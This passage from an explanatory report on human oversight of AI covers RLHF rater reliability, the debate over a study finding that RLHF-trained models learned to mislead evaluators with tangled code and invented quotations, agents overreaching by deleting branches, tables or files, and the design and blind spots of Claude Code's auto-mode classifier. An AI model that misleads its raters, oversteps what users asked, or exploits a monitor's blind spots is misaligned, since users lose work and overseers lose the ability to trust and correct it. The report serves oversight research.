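| Students | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The choice of labeller made almost no difference on the easy task, but on the hard one the expert's labels led to a score six points higher than the crowd's. The test may favour the expert slightly because other experts supplied the answers. Labelling restaurant reviews is also very different from comparing two explanations of a drug interaction, where the gap could be much bigger.

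The AI model's agreement score is easy to misread because it comes from running the same model five times, so it mostly measures how consistent the model is with itself. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn more generally that people can agree because they have misread the instructions in the same way. Two of the students did something similar when they marked topics as "neutral", instead of leaving them blank, whenever a review didn't mention them.

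### Raters who contradict themselves

Some ratings may not reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness score of 100, and gave a differently worded request for much the same thing a score of 0.

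These contradictions skewed the ratings, whereas random ones would mostly have cancelled out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

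The judgements left after filtering aren't necessarily the right ones. A rater who scores every prompt at 95 is perfectly consistent but may not be reading them. Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to contradict themselves, which might explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. They do show that a developer's choice of raters, which looks like routine data cleaning, can change what the model learns to treat as harmful.

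### Did RLHF teach models to mislead their raters?

So far only the raters have varied, but training also changes the answers, and a model might learn to make mistakes that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The reading task had two versions, one using a reward model trained on judgements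 of similar arguments and the other using one trained on general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

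The models' real accuracy barely improved. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model had learned to write tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tend to try. In the reading task, it invented more convincing quotations and statistics.

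*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard example of RLHF going wrong by accident, but its reading experiments have serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

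Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed at around 50%. They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy dropped to near chance, but the pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

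*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that cutting long inputs is common outside the biggest laboratories, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated a rater with no time to read it. The second argument is weak for the version with general chatbot preferences, and their original paper had presented the training as standard practice. The critics seem right that the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

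The programming result holds up better. The software also cut about a third of the prompts there and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. A company whose raters check code that lightly would create the same incentive. The critics also accept that training on human approval gives a model a reason to mislead people, and the experiments on judge hacking in the previous section show models misleading AI judges. Nobody has yet measured how much models mislead human raters in a well-built system.

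The original study also didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show whether better raters would have been fooled less.

### What are raters for?

Hiring better raters assumes there is a right answer for them to know. Coyne argues that developers use raters for three purposes, often without saying which, and that each calls for different people.

Raters can apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to look at. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI said that it aligned the model to the researchers' preferences. The company preferred raters who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. A good rater in this role imitates the developer's judgement well, and the developer can overrule any rating it dislikes.

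Raters can also supply evidence about something the developer doesn't know. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category, because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter the raters by agreement. A developer who wants to know whether a medication dose is correct should look for raters who know about medication, while one who wants to know whether a joke offends people needs a sample of the community whose standards are at issue.

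Finally, raters can have authority to decide. There may be no correct answer for an expert to find about whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed political question, and the decision affects everyone. For such cases, Coyne suggests a kind of mini-legislature of randomly chosen, representative people whose decision the developer agrees in advance to respect. Being hired as an ordinary contractor does not give a rater this authority.

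Leaving everything to the developer's judgement gives a few people a lot of power over what everybody's chatbot says, but it also makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Giving raters authority makes the decision more democratic, but a company could advertise that the public decided while quietly removing the raters who disagreed with it. Developers also have a fair claim to choose their own product's tone, and small choices such as whether a chatbot uses exclamation marks don't need a citizens' panel.

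How to interpret the 18.6% figure depends on the raters' role. Removing people who contradict themselves is sensible if raters are there to supply evidence. But if they are there to represent the public, the filter takes votes away from people who tend to be more permissive, and it needs a much better justification.

Many safety questions combine a fact with a value. An engineer can judge whether a set of instructions would disable a reactor's safety systems, but shouldn't decide, at least not alone, how much risk a chatbot should accept to answer students' questions about reactors. Coyne recommends separating such questions and giving them to different raters, which is more work but seems clearly better than asking one person whether an answer is "good". The recommendation leaves open how much weight each rating should get when they conflict.

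### Hiring, testing and replacing raters

Skilled human ratings are expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement in the reading task and up to $9 for a correct ten-minute judgement of a program. Donhauser and colleagues paid crowdworkers about £0.41 to have three people label one review. Labelling a review with an AI model on their own hardware would cost at most about a quarter of a US cent, while a top commercial model would cost around $0.36, close to the price of crowdworkers. They give no price per label for the expert, who spent several hours correcting existing labels and would have needed much longer to label from scratch.

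Hiring experts therefore makes most sense for questions like GPQA's, where ordinary raters are close to guessing. For simpler judgements, a developer may get more from clearer instructions. A rubric replaces "which answer is better?" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is factually correct or whether it gives financial advice. Coyne cites evidence that rating each quality separately works better than giving one overall rating. Good rubrics take time to write. The two experts who prepared the test answers for the restaurant reviews discussed their disagreements and revised the rules after each batch, and their agreement on the hard task rose from 63 to 77 over five batches. A rubric also can't supply missing knowledge, so a rater who can't tell whether a dose is correct still won't be able to when the rubric asks about it separately.

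Closer supervision also has drawbacks. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of workers at IBM for about a year. The workers wrote and corrected conversations for testing chatbots, which is harder than picking between two answers. One group worked inside the company, talked directly to the researchers and earned an hourly wage. The other worked for an outside service, earned money per task and got all its feedback through an intermediary. The inside group's conversations were better, but fewer and less varied. Because the groups differed in both pay and feedback, the study can't show which mattered more.

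AI raters are cheap, and Coyne reports early studies in which they did about as well as people or better on benchmarks. In one common version, the developer writes a list of principles and a model judges which answer follows them better. The main risk is the one in the right-hand column of the first table, since collecting more ratings from the same model won't cancel its mistakes. Similarly, larger juries of identical models judged debates no better than smaller ones. Developers can also keep people as raters and give them AI-written critiques, or use statistics to give more weight to reliable raters.

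To find out which raters are reliable, developers mix in test items whose answers they already know. Writing these by hand takes expert time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found that reward models' high-confidence predictions closely matched human choices between pairs of answers, which suggests that these pairs could serve as test items without experts having to write them. But such pairs are probably easy, so they would identify inattentive raters but not those who don't know the subject. If the reward model already scores confident-sounding answers too highly, the test could even penalise raters who aren't swayed by them.

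The records needed to audit old ratings are often missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets available to outsiders may not identify the rater and usually leave out how long the person had been working and what they had just read. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters a few items twice, which takes little extra work and reveals contradictions. Repetition won't reveal a bias that a rater applies every time, such as a preference for confident answers. To detect that, a developer needs someone who knows the subject to write pairs in which the confident answer is deliberately wrong and the hedged one is right.

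## Approving and reviewing what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or using websites. The person who set the task can approve or refuse steps along the way and review the result at the end. When an agent works on someone's computer, a mistake can take effect within seconds, whereas a rater's mistake reaches users only after a developer has trained a model on it.

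### What a permission prompt asks of the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When the agent proposes a command, the user sees its text and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind.

To judge a command, the user has to know what it does, what it will affect on their system, whether it falls within what they asked for, and whether they could undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern, and tried to delete them. A user who knew that colleagues might depend on remote branches could have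 refused, but to anyone else the command would have seemed to do what they had asked.

Even an expert would miss the harm in other commands. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a program called "./tool", and the agent proposes that command. The program deploys the project but also replaces one of the project's source files with a comment. An approval prompt would show only "./tool", and the program is compiled, so opening it wouldn't reveal readable code. In a second case, a database command that the user requested also deletes three tables.

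*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives "python3 setup.py" as another example, since the command looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt shown to the user contained too little information. A few reports involved both problems.

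*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that technical users can judge an action from the raw command, but non-technical users typically can't. However, a command like "./tool" runs a program without showing what it does, so even technical users probably couldn't judge it. Their expertise would help only if it led them to run the program on a spare copy of the files first.

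### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured how often people refuse a plainly dangerous command and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested an automatic classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, on the same commands.

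The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the classifier alone.

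Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

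The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had changed the default. Its researchers know what their classifier looks for, so the planted commands may have been easy for it to catch. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. That would make them look more careless than they are at work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might get through more often.

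The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate for the testers. The classifier has one from an earlier test, in which it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic doesn't break down the testers' results by skill, so the results don't show how much skill matters. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these problems to change which did better, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a careful engineer would catch on a company's live database.

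### What a 97% approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect checker would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were fine. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

People treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language and interrupts the user only once, so users probably read it more carefully. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

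Many users have chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In those sessions, nobody takes the first of the three steps in a check, which is to look at all.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". If nearly half of people read each request carefully, they should catch more than the 13.6%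 of plainly dangerous commands caught in the other study, although that study involved different people in different circumstances.

### The classifier that took over

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version of Claude Code made it the starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

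In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project's files without asking, since the user can review and undo those edits with version control. The classifier checks most other actions before they run. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. On ordinary actions, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%.

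The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This stops the agent from influencing the classifier's decision with its explanations, and makes it harder for hostile text on a web page to do so. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

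Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The agent may also ask the user directly after a block. Users can write rules that forbid certain actions or always require the user's approval, and these rules apply before the classifier (Anthropic, *Configure auto mode*). They can also switch to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut (Anthropic, *Permission modes*). To send code or secrets outside the organisation, they have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, because Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve this.

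The classifier's catch rate depends on the kind of case. Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Only the user knows what they meant, so the classifier has to estimate it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

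The classifier can also miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* found that auto mode allowed both "./tool" and the command that deleted the tables. When the approver was first given a short report of what each command changed when run in an isolated copy, it blocked both.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

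Auto mode better protects users who would otherwise click through approval prompts, because the protection no longer depends on their skill or attention. Browsers made a similar change when they began blocking dangerous sites by default. But Anthropic's engineers write that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

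Users can't always tell who is doing the checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude sometimes approved an action automatically while its setting read "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking. A draft does little harm, but a user relying on that setting would have thought they were approving everything.

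### What experienced users do differently

In February 2026, before the default changed, Anthropic published data on how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the results. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

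Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This could be a skill, since someone who knows where an agent tends to fail can save their attention for those places. Similarly, 76.6% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected.

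It could also be untested trust. Anthropic's report, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints in part, describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some people may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who had a bad early experience may also have quit the product long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

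The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. That would require knowing how many harmful actions they let through, and neither figure measures that. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because the user already had enough help.

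The best available evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people reviewed an agent's code. People who knew the programming language better caught more faults, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from experience with agents. Still, it suggests that using agents a lot makes people comfortable with delegating without making them better at checking.

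Users also do much of their supervising after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns but objected to the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had reported that on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The agent's questions may therefore be a less dependable safeguard than Anthropic's figures imply.

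### Reviewing finished work

People who let an agent run have to judge what it produced. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. The agent they used browses the web and keeps a record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

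In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

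The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. Reviewers caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is uncertain. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price, and the flowchart displayed the steps more prominently than the price.

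For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements. Each requirement had a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant part of the record. Reviewers judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the new interface for four and the old one for the rest.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
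| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

A safeguard should catch errors, and the new interface did not appear to help reviewers catch more of them. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the old interface.

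The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A designer could avoid this, for instance by having a separate system verify each requirement. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. But reviewers' confidence rose most when they were wrong, which would give them little reason to ask anyone else.

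### Confident, busy and wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at where reviews go wrong. Each of their 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect, a fault that the checks didn't detect, in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

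Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a result. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, so asking people how sure they were would have been a poor way to find bad reviews.

Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking. One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far each review got, which shows where the 43 unfixed defects slipped through:

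| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. Telling these people to check more would probably have led to more reruns of the same example. They needed to work out what could be wrong with this particular program, which takes knowledge of the subject.

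Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These results come close to measuring how the ability to fix such defects varies with skill, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced programmers left more than 40% of the defects in place. The less skilled participants were no less confident, so they had no warning that the task was beyond them.

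Feedback helped participants fix more silent defects. After three tasks, they saw how their first solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, though no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and people who have just learned that a study contains hidden faults will look for them. At work, a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, in which case nobody gets this feedback.

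A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures will get worse as agents improve. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, so people skim and approve. Because the agent is usually right, they rarely have to intervene, and they gradually lose their practice at the task and their sense of what the agent is doing. This leaves them badly prepared to notice when it makes a serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983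 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even less careful. This is the same problem as raters rewarding the wrong answers, except that it occurs in everyday use.

The tester study and Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment both show people missing a lot within a single session. Evidence that people lose skill over months or years is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early work that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of this shows that programmers who use agents become worse at catching an agent's mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback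 loop only as a possibility.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary but doubt they are enough, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface illustrates why. A third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. The reply is that nobody has built such agents, and that training on user approval can't produce them if the approvals are careless.

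Auto mode increases the concern about lost awareness. It hands control back after the classifier blocks three actions in a row as dangerous. The user, who may not have looked at the session for an hour, then has to work out why the agent tried them. Nobody has published a test of how well people do this.

### Fewer decisions, better placed

Anthropic draws a different lesson from the same failures, arguing that requiring manual approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions (an invented total), of which 10 are dangerous. A person approving every action would have to find one dangerous action per thousand. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would flag about 48 actions, including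 eight dangerous ones. A person reviewing only the flagged actions would have far more time for each, and about one in six would be dangerous. The other two dangerous actions would go through without review.

It is less clear whether people use that extra time well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day with an assistant that handled their email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language.

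| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model screened actions and asked about some | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The screening model chose very well which actions to send to people, since the ten it sent included all seven unrequested ones. People still blocked no more of the unrequested actions than when they had to approve everything. But with 18 prompts in about ten minutes, they may never have grown tired, which would have left little fatigue for the screening to relieve.

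Setting rules in advance did worst. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected. But Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the reason, and some people in this group joined later and weren't randomly assigned.

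Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 allowed that call, and many people would welcome it. It is harder to excuse the 12 who let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer interruptions, but with more effort from people at each one. They suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, and that it stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, preferably offering alternatives. They also suggest that people regularly do the task without AI and that several people rotate through long supervision shifts. Employers could plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training,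 although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance.

These proposals leave open which decisions the user should still make. An action the user can easily undo hardly needs a prompt. An action they can't undo and can't understand needs a different checker, because asking them adds a step but little protection. Prompts are most useful when an action would be hard to reverse and the answer depends on what the user wants, such as whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server.

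## Relying on trained professionals: radiology and the EU AI Act

When users can't judge an AI's output, a trained professional could judge it for them. Hospitals already do this with radiologists, who read scans alongside an AI's suggestions and have years of training and the authority to overrule it. The European Union's AI Act will require a version of this arrangement for many risky uses of AI, and medicine offers some of the best evidence on how well it works.

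### What the Act demands

The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates people's credit or assists in robotic surgery.

Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that put a system on the market. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

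Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals or banks. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally.

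The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate, although a false match in that work could lead to an arrest. Requiring two people also doesn't guarantee that both will check carefully. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

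### Later dates, and an uncertain future for medical AI

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, exams and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

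Radiology software might be exempt from most of the Act's requirements. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where very few provisions apply. Medical device law would still cover them. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

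### What counts as competent?

The Act doesn't define competence or specify how anyone should demonstrate it. Articles 14 and 26 don't require overseers to pass an exam, meet a minimum catch rate or be tested with planted errors. Gaube and colleagues list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the basic questions researchers still have to answer.

Technical standards might eventually fill the gap, since the Act presumes that a company complies if it follows them. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart, which can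 show who has authority over a system but not whether that person would recognise a bad output.

The July amendment also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Companies used to have to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among people who work with AI. Now they have to support the development of that literacy, but they needn't guarantee any specific level in any individual. That is fair to a small firm that can pay for a course but can't control what each employee learns. However, it makes a record of training even weaker evidence of an overseer's skill. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

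The duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts most of this responsibility on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether someone had "remained aware" of the bias.

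Some vagueness is defensible, because the same articles cover exam marking and surgery, and no single required rate of catching errors would suit both. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk. But without any agreed measure, a deployer will be tempted to treat professional qualifications as proof of competence, which works only if qualified people reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

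The best-known test of this assumption is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

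| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time, and moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than inexperienced ones.

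The groups perform almost equally well when the AI is right. Based on these figures, if the AI were right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the inexperienced group and 80% for the most experienced. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could therefore easily miss that the inexperienced group was much more vulnerable to the AI's errors.

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than work with and without AI, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The 45.5% figure is a rough estimate because the most experienced group had only five people. A wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

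### Which clinicians gain from AI?

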